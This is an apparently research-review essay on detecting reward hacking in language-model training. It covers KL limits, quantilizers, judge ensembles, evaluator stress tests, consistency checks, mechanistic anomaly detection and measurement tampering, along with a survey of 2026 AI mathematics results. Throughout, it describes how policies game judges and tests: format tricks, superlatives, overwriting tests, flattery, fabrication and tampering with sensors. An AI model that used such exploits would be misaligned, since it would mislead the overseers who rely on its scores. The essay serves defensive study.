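In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimization. The abstract, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, picks at random from the best few of the options a trusted source would produce, rather than searching for the single best one.

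A quantilizer set to 1/1,000 ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and samples from the top thousandth, keeping their relative probabilities. No response becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy does some kind of harm once in a million responses, the quantilizer does it at most once in a thousand. This holds for every kind of harm, including those nobody has thought of, so developers don't need to tell exploits from improvements. They only need good reason to believe the reference policy rarely does serious harm.

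The same factor also limits improvements. The quantilizer gives the 1-in-10,000 answer at most 10% of the time, and only if the proxy reward ranks it in the top thousandth. Quantilizers work best when much better answers are already fairly common. If one reference response in 50 is excellent and the proxy reward ranks those highest, a quantilizer set to 1/50 always gives an excellent response and multiplies the risk of any harm by at most 50.

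A limit on KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. The quantilizer set to 1/1,000 has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and would give a one-in-a-million response at most 0.1% of the time. Another policy with the same KL divergence could give that response about 55% of the time. KL divergence averages the changes over all of a policy's responses, so a policy can make one response far more likely if it changes the rest very little.

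### Why closeness to a human imitator may not be enough

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen and colleagues consider a policy that maximizes a reward within a KL limit of a reference policy that imitates trusted people. They worry that a very good imitator gives some probability to things those people would never do, especially in situations it hasn't seen before.

Suppose the imitator is *Bayesian*, meaning that it weighs each hypothesis about the people by its prior probability and by how well that hypothesis predicts their past behaviour. One hypothesis is that they always give helpful replies. Another is that they give helpful replies until some simple event first happens, and send empty replies from then on. Both predict the records equally well until the event happens, so more records from before it don't change the odds between them.

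If the odds against the second hypothesis start at 10,000 to 1, they are still 10,000 to 1 after a million records. When the event does happen, a policy can start sending empty replies at a cost of about 9.2 nats. After the first few, the imitator itself expects more of them, so continuing costs almost nothing. If empty replies happen to earn a high proxy reward, the policy has found an exploit that it can use from then on for a single payment of 9.2 nats. (The numbers and the empty replies are invented for illustration.)

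Cohen and colleagues show that their result doesn't depend on the amount of training data. The safe KL limit rises as the imitator learns, but extremely slowly. They conclude that developers who want an imitator to restrain a goal-directed agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation. Real language models learn by gradually adjusting their parameters and at best roughly approximate the ideal, so it isn't clear how much this problem affects them.

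If they do have it, a KL limit can restrict a better response more than an exploit. The exploit in the example is simple and requires 9.2 nats of KL regardless of its length. The twenty-step proof requires 22 nats, although every step is a fairly common choice. A limit of 15 nats would allow the exploit but prevent the policy from always writing the proof.

The researchers still consider KL divergence better than *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets a policy move 1% of its probability to any response, even one the reference policy would never give, whereas a KL limit keeps such a response impossible.

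### Pressure to loosen the limit

Developers use reward training to get something better than the reference policy, so they have an obvious reason to raise a limit once they see that it is holding a model back. A limit of a few nats on each move, for example, would have kept any policy from always playing move 37. Competition adds to the pressure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026), OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars of computing power on the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize) only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had already solved at least one. That decision didn't involve a KL limit, but a company that reacts this way to a rival's results would probably find it hard to keep a limit that its rivals didn't have.

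Developers can also accidentally loosen a limit by changing the reference policy. Suppose they use best-of-1,000 sampling, train a model to imitate the winners, make that model the new reference policy and repeat the process. Each round stays within a limit of 5.9 nats. But the best of 1,000 responses that are each the best of 1,000 is the best of a million, so after two rounds the policy is 12.8 nats from the original reference. A harmful response that the original policy gave once in a billion times can now occur up to once in a thousand.

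Moving the reference policy can be reasonable if people check each round's responses before the next one starts, as in the iterated training that Wolf and colleagues studied. A better reference policy also reduces the KL divergence needed to give good answers. If a new model gives the 1-in-10,000 answer once in 100 responses, always giving it takes 4.6 nats instead of 9.2, so developers can get better answers under the same KL limit. Some exploits may also be more common in the new model's responses.

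### Mathematics in 2026

Until recently, the idea that language models could produce outputs better than anything in their training data was fairly speculative, although AI systems had done so in games such as Go. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found published solutions that the maintainer of a website about these problems hadn't known about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

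The following May, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. OpenAI published both a paper and a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

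On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026). Each result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

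A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others. It says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (2026), but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that outside experts found the error in the withdrawn papers. The seventeen withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because few people had time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

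If Sutherland is right, a detector that flagged all 722 manuscripts as too unusual to trust would be wrong about most of them. The picture might be very different for the model's raw output. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model wrote a confident proof for each of the 4,000 problems and that only 372 of these were right. The same detector would then be right about 91% of the time, so selection alone could take it from the left column of the first table to somewhere beyond the right one. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, because he considers this part of open science. That record would also help to show how common errors were before selection. (Some of the wrong proofs would be plain failures rather than exploits.)

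The sign error also suggests that novelty would be a weak signal for telling a correct proof from a flawed one. A correct proof and a copy with one sign reversed differ by perhaps a single token in a long manuscript, so they would be nearly equally improbable under a reference policy and, presumably, about equally far from its usual responses.

Impressions of the manuscripts weren't much more reliable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. OpenAI's own model GPT-5.6 Sol called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Neither reaction shows that a result is false.

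One of the high-profile claims concerned the *Riemann Hypothesis*, a conjecture from 1859 that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real part 1/2. A manuscript in the October release claimed the weaker result that no zeros have real part above 7/8. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's model, in 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is valid and that it proves the right statement. The full hypothesis implies the October claim, so that claim is true even if the manuscript's argument is unsound.

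The episode also shows how a base rate can stop being reliable. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Anyone who dismissed them all unread would have had an excellent record until that November, when they would have dismissed the most important one. Forecasters relied on the past too. According to Understanding AI, *superforecasters* (people with unusually good records of prediction) had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

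*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's Lean proof with the accompanying paper and finds that they don't match. In one place, for example, OpenAI's paper states a stronger estimate than the code proves. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, still thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

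In October, OpenAI claimed that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another Millennium problem. On November 10, five outside physicists accepted the result after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) reports that they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. A physics blogger objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement excludes. If the blogger is right, the proof can be valid and still not be the advance that OpenAI announced.

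### Where no checker exists

A few months before these releases, OpenAI tried its model on ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Lean has since made this much easier for results that have a formal proof, but it doesn't help assess the qualities that mathematicians disagreed about most in the October manuscripts.

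Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his field and considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A Lean proof can't show whether a paper is clear or its question was worth answering.

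Most of what people want from a letter of recommendation, an essay or a piece of advice is of this kind. Developers can't formally verify 42% of a model's letters and use the results to estimate how many of the others are good. They could ask people, whose judgment is also limited, or wait for the consequences. An employer who hired the student because of the letter about the mislabelled bottle might know after a year whether it had described her well. Training would have ended long before then, and the developers would still not know whether 90% or 30% of the detector's 900 flags were right.

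## Can changing the output or adding a second measurement separate the two?

Worlds A and B looked identical because the detector had only the responses, the models' internal states and one set of scores. A developer can collect other kinds of evidence, and each can separate exploits from genuine improvements if a further assumption holds.

| What the developer adds | What has to be true | Who supplies the assumption |
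|---|---|---|
| Scores for edited versions of the response | The edits leave its real quality unchanged | Whoever designs and checks the edits |
| A second judge | Its errors are unrelated to the first judge's | Whoever picks the judges |
| What happens after somebody uses the response | Quality affects the outcome and the score doesn't | Whoever decides what causes what |
| A proof checker or hidden tests | The formal statement or the tests capture the task | Whoever writes them |
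| The model's answers to related questions | A known rule connects the right answers | Whoever chooses the rule |

### Rewriting the response

Akter, Shihab and Sharma present the *Evaluator Stress Test* in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The test assumes that a real improvement should still score well after changes that don't affect quality. The paper applies it to language models trained against an automatic *judge*, either a reward model or a language model prompted to give marks. If a response's high score disappears when its bullet points are rewritten as paragraphs, the score was probably due to the bullet points.

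For each response y, the method writes five versions in a different format, for instance without headers. It also writes five versions with different content in the same format, for instance a paraphrase or an extract of the main points. The judge J scores them all, and the method averages the changes in score:

Δ_fmt = E[J(y) − J(T_fmt(y))]

Δ_cnt = E[J(y) − J(T_cnt(y))]

Here T_fmt and T_cnt are the two kinds of edit. The statistic is the share of the total change that comes from format:

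G = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The method flags a response if G is above a threshold, which was 0.6 in the main experiments.

In one pair of summaries, the judge scored the worse one 8.2 out of 10 and the better one 8.1, while people scored them 5.1 and 7.9. Changing the better summary's format lowered its score by 0.08 and changing its content lowered it by 0.15, so G is about 0.35. Changing the worse summary's format lowered its score by 0.31, but changing its content raised it by 0.12, so G is about 1.6. Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but that holds only if neither kind of edit raises the score. The method still flags the worse summary here. If the content edits had raised its score by 0.35 instead of 0.12, the denominator would have been negative, G would have been about −7.8, and the method would not have flagged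 the exploit.

The method's edits to bullets and headers would not change the recommendation letter full of superlatives, so somebody would have to add an edit that deletes superlatives. That letter would then probably lose most of its score, while the letter about the mislabelled bottle would keep nearly all of it, which is the separation the developer wants. But whoever adds the edit has decided that superlatives are decoration. If a teacher who rarely praises anyone writes "the best student I have taught", that may be the most useful sentence in the letter, and the test would count its effect on the score as evidence of gaming. Akter and colleagues found a similar problem with instruction following, where a model that adds useful headers may really be improving.

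### What the guarantee covers

Akter and colleagues also give a theorem. Let H(y) be the score that people would give. If G(y) is above the threshold τ, the theorem says that

E[J(y) − H(y)] ≥ (τ / (1 − τ)) · Δ_cnt − δ

minus a further allowance for mistakes in checking the edits. It assumes that valid edits change people's score by at most δ, except with a small probability, and that an automatic audit usually recognises which edits are valid. The paper puts δ at no more than 0.15.

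With τ = 0.6, the theorem guarantees that the judge overrates a summary by at least 1.5 · Δ_cnt − 0.15, which is positive only when Δ_cnt is above 0.1. For the worse summary, Δ_cnt is −0.12, so the bound is −0.33 and doesn't guarantee any overrating.

There is also a gap in the proof. If an edit leaves the real quality unchanged, then

J(y) − J(T_fmt(y)) = error(y) − error(T_fmt(y))

where the error is the judge's score minus the real quality. The change in score is therefore a difference between two errors, but the proof drops the second one, and neither assumption limits it. Suppose an answer deserves an 8 in any format, and the judge gives it 8 with bullet points and 5 without. The format accounts for 3 points, so the method will probably flag the version with bullet points, although its score is exactly right. The judge was underrating the plain version. The theorem needs a further assumption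 that the judge doesn't do this.

The same formula shows that the test will miss errors that are equally large in both versions, because they cancel out. For example, an invented event in a letter remains invented after any change of format. Akter and colleagues tested 150 examples each of confident fabrication, flattering agreement and made-up citations. The stress test alone caught 14%, 12% and 18% of them, respectively.

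### How well it works, and with how much human help

The full detector combines the stress test with a component that tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with people's and another that looks for right answers reached by invalid reasoning. On 1,200 cases that people had labelled, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2%, a recall of 78.6% and an F1 score (which combines the two) of 0.763. The paper gives the same figures for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Other tables give an overall precision of 71.7%, a recall of 75.2% and an F1 of 0.734, which are probably better estimates because they are close to the average of the eight. Without the stress test, F1 falls to 0.694.

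A program can compute G without human labels, but people use labelled cases to choose the threshold and combine the components. The correlation tracker relies on people most directly. In one experiment, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. According to the paper, the system needs no further labels after the initial calibration, apart from occasional audits and recalibration. It isn't clear how the tracker, which caught about 70% of the fabrications, flattery and false citations, could detect such a fall without new human scores.

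The edits also depend on human checks. One model measures how similar each edited version is to the original, another checks that each implies the other, and human raters judged 87% of a sample equivalent. When edits to the format failed this audit, the false-positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. About 17% of the responses were gaming the judge, so if recall stayed at 78.6%, the share of correct flags would fall from about 72% to 47%. Human spot checks brought the false-positive rate down to 4.2%. In 23 cases, raters saw a change of meaning that the audit had missed.

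The false-positive rate was only 3.2% on a set of legitimate improvements. This is encouraging, but the paper describes the improvements only as real gains in content quality, so they may not have been unusual.

The companion study of agents in games and simulations is less reassuring, because 42% of the 50 false alarms that Akter and colleagues examined were novel but legitimate strategies. For example, a simulated running robot tried moving backwards early in training, which eventually made it 12% more energy-efficient. The detector that flagged this improvement measures novelty, meaning how improbable an agent's actions are under a model of normal behaviour.

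### A second judge

In the two-worlds example, adding a second judge would distinguish the worlds if its errors were independent of the first judge's. Suppose its score is the real quality plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. Rare responses then average 0 in world A and 10 in world B. A detector that flags rare responses scoring below 5 is wrong about 5% of the time in either world. If the errors are also independent across responses, the average score of 100 rare responses is almost certain to show which world it is.

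If the second judge has the same flaw as the first, it also gives the rare responses 10 in world A, and the tie returns. If the judges share only part of the flaw, their scores are harder to interpret. Suppose the first judge gives the rare responses 10 on average and the second gives them 5. Their real quality could be 5 if the second judge is right, 0 if the second judge makes half of the first one's error, or 10 if the second judge underrates a new kind of answer.

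Adding more judges doesn't remove the problem, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They write the score from judge j as the real quality q plus an offset for the prompt and an error e_j. If a response's quality rises by any amount h and every judge's error falls by h, all the scores stay the same, and so does the amount by which the judges disagree. World B is world A with an h of about 10 on the rare responses. Afrin and Shihab conclude that scores can't reveal a shared error without an outside standard or a further assumption.

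Nor does disagreement between judges show how wrong their average is. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part c plus an individual part u, all independent. With J judges, the variance of the average error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

and the expected disagreement (the variance of the scores around their average) is

((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

In a hypothetical panel of four judges, the error they all share has a variance of 4 and each judge's individual error has a variance of 1. The panel's average error then has a variance of 4.25, and its disagreement is 0.75. In a second panel of four, the judges share no error and each individual error has a variance of 4, so the average error has a variance of 1 and the disagreement is 3. The second panel disagrees four times as much, but its average is far more accurate. An uncertainty penalty based on disagreement would therefore fall mostly on the better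 panel.

### How independent are real judges?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth about

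k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was no better than its best member, and on two further datasets it was clearly worse. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

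Some of the shared errors may be defensible interpretations, because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree. But nobody had trained a model to score well with this panel, and doing so would push the model towards the kinds of response that all nine judges overrate.

### Ensembles under optimization

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed Gao and colleagues' setup but trained five small reward models that differed only in random seed. One of their rules for combining the five scores took the lowest, and another took the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, gold reward did not decline under either rule, even with 25% of the training labels flipped. In reinforcement learning, the rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward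 model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Taking the lowest score protects against an exploit as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. But a single member that fails to recognise an improvement can also cause it to be rejected. If four judges give an unusual proof 9 and the fifth gives it 1 because it can't follow the argument, the proof's reward is 1.

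Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. Reward models with different pretraining made more varied errors and formed better ensembles. For example, when the largest reward models chose among a policy's summaries, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time if a single model chose it, 87.3% if five models with the same pretraining did, and 90% if five with different pretraining did.

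Even in the best ensembles, the members could be exploited in the same ways. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues think that all the members extrapolate in the same way far from their training data. If so, an ensemble is least useful far from that data, which is where extremal Goodhart occurs.

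Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with a separate language model that had not seen them. The language model detected more reward hacking. A developer who checks a policy with a reward model trained on the same data as the one used to train the policy may therefore miss errors that both reward models have learned.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of language models judged solutions to school-level math problems, and their combined verdict served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge.

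Afrin and Shihab ran a test in which the good answers really were unusual. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and only about 3% were correct. On 120 test problems, choosing the solution with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer 10% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. About 37% of the problems had a correct solution among the 32, so the panel missed nearly three-quarters of the available correct answers. Several more elaborate rules, including using the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, did no better than the plain average, within the margin of error.

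Measuring how much error the judges share requires a standard of quality from outside the panel. Any noise in that standard appears in every judge's measured error and looks exactly like a shared flaw. Afrin and Shihab show that two standards remove this effect if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Their method worked in simulations. On mathematics problems, where they could check the final answers, two language models kept out of the panel as possible standards ranked solutions somewhat alike (correlation 0.42). On open-ended prompts the two tended to rank responses in opposite orders (correlation −0.21), so at least one was a poor standard, and there was no answer key to show which.

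### Following the consequences

In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) tell faulty readings from real changes differently, by treating each quantity in a system as a true value and a recorded value. If only the recorded value is wrong, everything that depends on the true value behaves as usual, and they call this a *measurement anomaly*. In a *mechanistic anomaly*, the true value has changed, and the change also affects whatever depends on it.

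The method was tested on records of New York taxi trips. One record lists a trip of 9.4 miles that took 0.2 minutes, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. Covering that distance would require more than three times the speed of sound, and all the values that depend on distance are normal for a very short trip, so the recorded distance is almost certainly wrong. Another trip covered 1.8 miles and had a fare of $52, with a correspondingly high total charge. This trip really was priced differently, because trips to and from JFK airport had a flat fare.

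The method needs a *causal graph*, a diagram of which quantities directly affect which others. For a given record, the method considers which values might have gone wrong and how, and prefers explanations with fewer separate failures. On a physical test device with anomalies of medium strength, it identified about 90% of the affected quantities when the researchers supplied the correct graph, but it did worse with a graph learned from data.

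Reward training has the same structure. The gold reward is the true value and the proxy reward is the reading, so an exploit is a measurement anomaly and an improvement is a mechanistic one. If the letter about the mislabelled bottle is really better, it should help employers make better decisions, while the letter of superlatives, whose score is inflated, should not.

Suhr and colleagues show that the two kinds of anomaly can't be told apart when the anomalous quantity affects nothing else, even with unlimited data. A response during training is usually in this position, because the judge scores it and nobody uses it for anything else. Their model also assumes that the recorded value doesn't feed back into the system, whereas reward training uses every score to change the policy. Finally, it assumes that anomalies are rare, which stops being true once a policy has learned an exploit.

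A developer could avoid some of these problems by giving a sample of responses to users and recording what happens, as long as the score doesn't influence the outcome. An employer who saw a letter's score, for example, might let it affect the hiring decision. Someone also has to decide which outcomes depend on quality. If employers hire more applicants whose letters use superlatives, that may only show that employers are fooled too. Suhr and colleagues have tested the method on tables of measurements, not language models, so applying it to reward training is an analogy.

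### Standards that a computer can check

A proof checker removes the judge's errors only about whether a proof establishes its formal statement, and people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but mistakenly writes that some even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The proof "4 = 2 + 2" passes. The checker has made no mistake, but the result is an exploit of the specification. The argument over whether OpenAI's Yang–Mills code proves the official problem or a weaker one is also about the statement.

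For ordinary programs, developers often use *hidden tests*, which check a program on cases that the model hasn't seen. A program that has memorised the answers to the visible tests will normally fail them. Hidden tests are a second measurement whose errors are largely independent of those of the visible tests, but they cover only a sample of inputs. A program that is right on 90% of inputs passes ten random hidden tests about 35% of the time and fifty about 0.5% of the time. The errors become less independent if the developer uses the hidden results as a reward, because the model can then learn to exploit gaps in the hidden tests. Hidden tests can also reject good work, for example if they require an output format that the instructions never mentioned.

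A computable standard can also be uninformative. Afrin and Shihab tried to use programming tasks with tests as one of their quality standards, but their small generator failed every task, so the results couldn't distinguish better programs from worse ones. Matching final answers to mathematics problems gave them a usable standard, although it can't detect a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

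In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as an exploit and nobody has to read the code.

This gives developers a reliable supply of exploits and a way to compare how readily different models cheat. It can't show how a detector treats genuine improvements, because the tasks don't allow any. A detector that flagged every successful program would score perfectly on them. The method also works only if the instructions and the changed test really contradict each other. If the instructions are ambiguous and the test picks an unexpected reading, a program that passes may be honest. People still have to judge the specification, but only once for each task instead of once for each response.

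### Checking answers against each other

When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can still check whether a model contradicts itself. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) propose this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and apply it to chess, forecasts and legal decisions. For example, a strong chess program sometimes gives very different evaluations to two positions that are equivalent under the rules.

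Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. The right probabilities add up to 100%, so the errors in the two forecasts total at least 20 points, and at least one forecast is off by 10 or more. The check proves this without any knowledge of the event, but it doesn't show which forecast is wrong. The stress test has the same limit, since a change in score after a harmless edit shows that one of the two scores is wrong but not which one.

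People supply the rules and can get them subtly wrong. A chess position and its left-right mirror image have the same value only if neither player can still castle, because castling works differently on the two sides of the board. A tester who forgot this would report errors the program hadn't made.

Passing the checks is much weaker evidence. A proof that uses the same false lemma throughout may never contradict itself, and a policy trained to pass the checks could learn to make its mistakes consistently. A model that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question gives consistent probabilities for an event and its opposite, but its forecasts are useless.

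## Does looking inside the model help?

Hidden tests and consistency checks cover only a model's final output. A developer can also examine the calculation that produced it, which may differ between an exploit and an improvement even when their scores are equal. There was no such difference between Worlds A and B because the models' internal states were assumed to be the same in both, but real cases may be less closely matched. For example, a model that overwrites a test file presumably calculates something different from one that repairs the program, although the tests pass for both.

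In November 2022 Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a way to use such differences, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of finding out what a model knows but doesn't report.) Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output if the model produced it for unusual internal reasons, whether or not the output itself looks unusual.

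His example has a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same in both cases. The proposal has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which nobody tampered with the cameras.
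2. Find the reason inside the model why its predictions in these cases show a diamond.
3. For a new case, check whether the same reason explains the prediction, and flag the case if it doesn't.

### New answers from familiar reasoning

Looking inside the model could help because a very unusual response can still have ordinary causes. For example, a limit on KL divergence could exclude the twenty-step proof discussed earlier, although each step is a fairly common choice. A mechanistic detector whose trusted cases were short, correct proofs might accept this proof, because the model would be making the same kind of inference as in those proofs, twenty times. An exploit that works by confusing the checker should involve some calculation that the short proofs never needed.

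Developers can look inside the policy to investigate why it wrote a response, or inside the reward model to investigate why it gave the response a high score. For example, the reward model may have scored one of the two recommendation letters highly for its evidence about the student and the other for its positive words.

The second step is the hard one because nobody can yet fully explain why a large model produces a given output. Experiments so far use simpler substitutes, such as a distance between internal features.

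### Alice's hard questions and Bob's

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to our question in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". For instance, with "Bob" in the prompt, a model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 14 = 36. They trained eight base models on each of twelve sets of questions, which produced 96 models.

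The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set. A probe at each layer of the model turns the activations into the odds that a statement is true, so each question gets a list of numbers, one per layer. The detector scores a new question by the Mahalanobis distance of its list from those of the easy questions.

The test compares Alice's hardest quarter with Bob's hardest quarter. Both groups are harder than anything in the trusted set, so a detector that responded only to difficulty would do no better than chance. The average AUROC over the sets of questions was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. The lowest averages came from the two kinds of probe that needed almost no labels, including the consistency probes that Farquhar and colleagues criticised. One of the two best kinds scored at least 0.994 on eight sets of questions, but only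 0.79 to 0.88 on the other three. On two of those three, training had barely taught the models Bob's mistakes, so there was probably less to detect.

This is good evidence that a detector can tolerate one kind of novelty while catching something else. But the two groups weren't equally novel. Alice's hard questions differ from the trusted ones only in difficulty, while Bob's also differ in the name. A detector that measured only total unfamiliarity inside the model might also have ranked Bob's questions higher.

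AUROC also does not account for the choice of a threshold. In an invented example, Alice's easy questions lie about 3 units from the centre, her hard questions about 6 and Bob's hard questions about 12. The AUROC is perfect, but a threshold of 5, which looks sensible from the easy questions, would flag all of Alice's hard answers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make choosing a threshold difficult.

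As described, the test counts all of Bob's hard questions as anomalies, including those his rule happens to get right. That is correct for a detector of unusual reasons, but it means an anomaly isn't necessarily a mistake.

In the same study, a probe trained on Alice's easy questions separated true from false statements on Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.79, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers reached 0.53. So these models still represented much of the truth while giving Bob's answer. A probe like the first could expose an exploit that the policy represents as wrong, but not a flawed proof that it represents as correct.

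Johnston and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in a follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They tried many kinds of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think the techniques may be good enough for low-stakes uses but probably need to improve for high-stakes ones.

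### Real and faked success

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which automatic measurements can all indicate success when the task has failed. One dataset uses short Python programs that describe a robber and a protector acting on a vault. The measurements are the vault's maximum shine, maximum hardness and printed contents. In one program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, the robber takes the glass, and the diamond stays in place. In another, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the functions that return shine and contents.

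A trusted set contains only simple cases, in which the measurements are always right. Both the real and the faked successes in the test lie outside it. Roger and colleagues say that a good detector should not flag a real success merely because it differs from the trusted cases, and that this distinguishes their task from ordinary anomaly detection.

One of their methods relies on the assumption that faked successes are stranger than real ones. The researchers train a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, which may be real or faked, in the hope that it will be more confident that the fakes are untrusted. For another method, they train a probe to recognise cases in which the measurements disagree, because disagreement suggests something like tampering. They then use the probe on cases where all the measurements are positive.

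The second method relies on a proposed structural difference between real and faked success. Failed tampering can leave evidence, whereas a system that never tampers may never produce strong evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose the diamond is gone and a system tries to fool three sensors, with a 90% chance of success on each. It fools all three in 73% of attempts, and in the other 27% some sensors report a diamond and others don't. The developer can learn from these mixed cases what tampering looks like inside the model, without anyone labeling the successful 73%.

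In reward training, the corresponding evidence might be a program that returns memorised answers to some tests and fails the rest. But a genuine attempt with a bug also passes some tests and fails others, so mixed results are weaker evidence there than in the vault.

On the vault programs and on a set of stories about an AI with a profit target, both methods beat simple baselines. The paper's discussion says that the best techniques almost matched probes trained on the true answers, but its results section says that none came close. On an artificial task about rewriting texts, both methods beat the baselines by a smaller margin.

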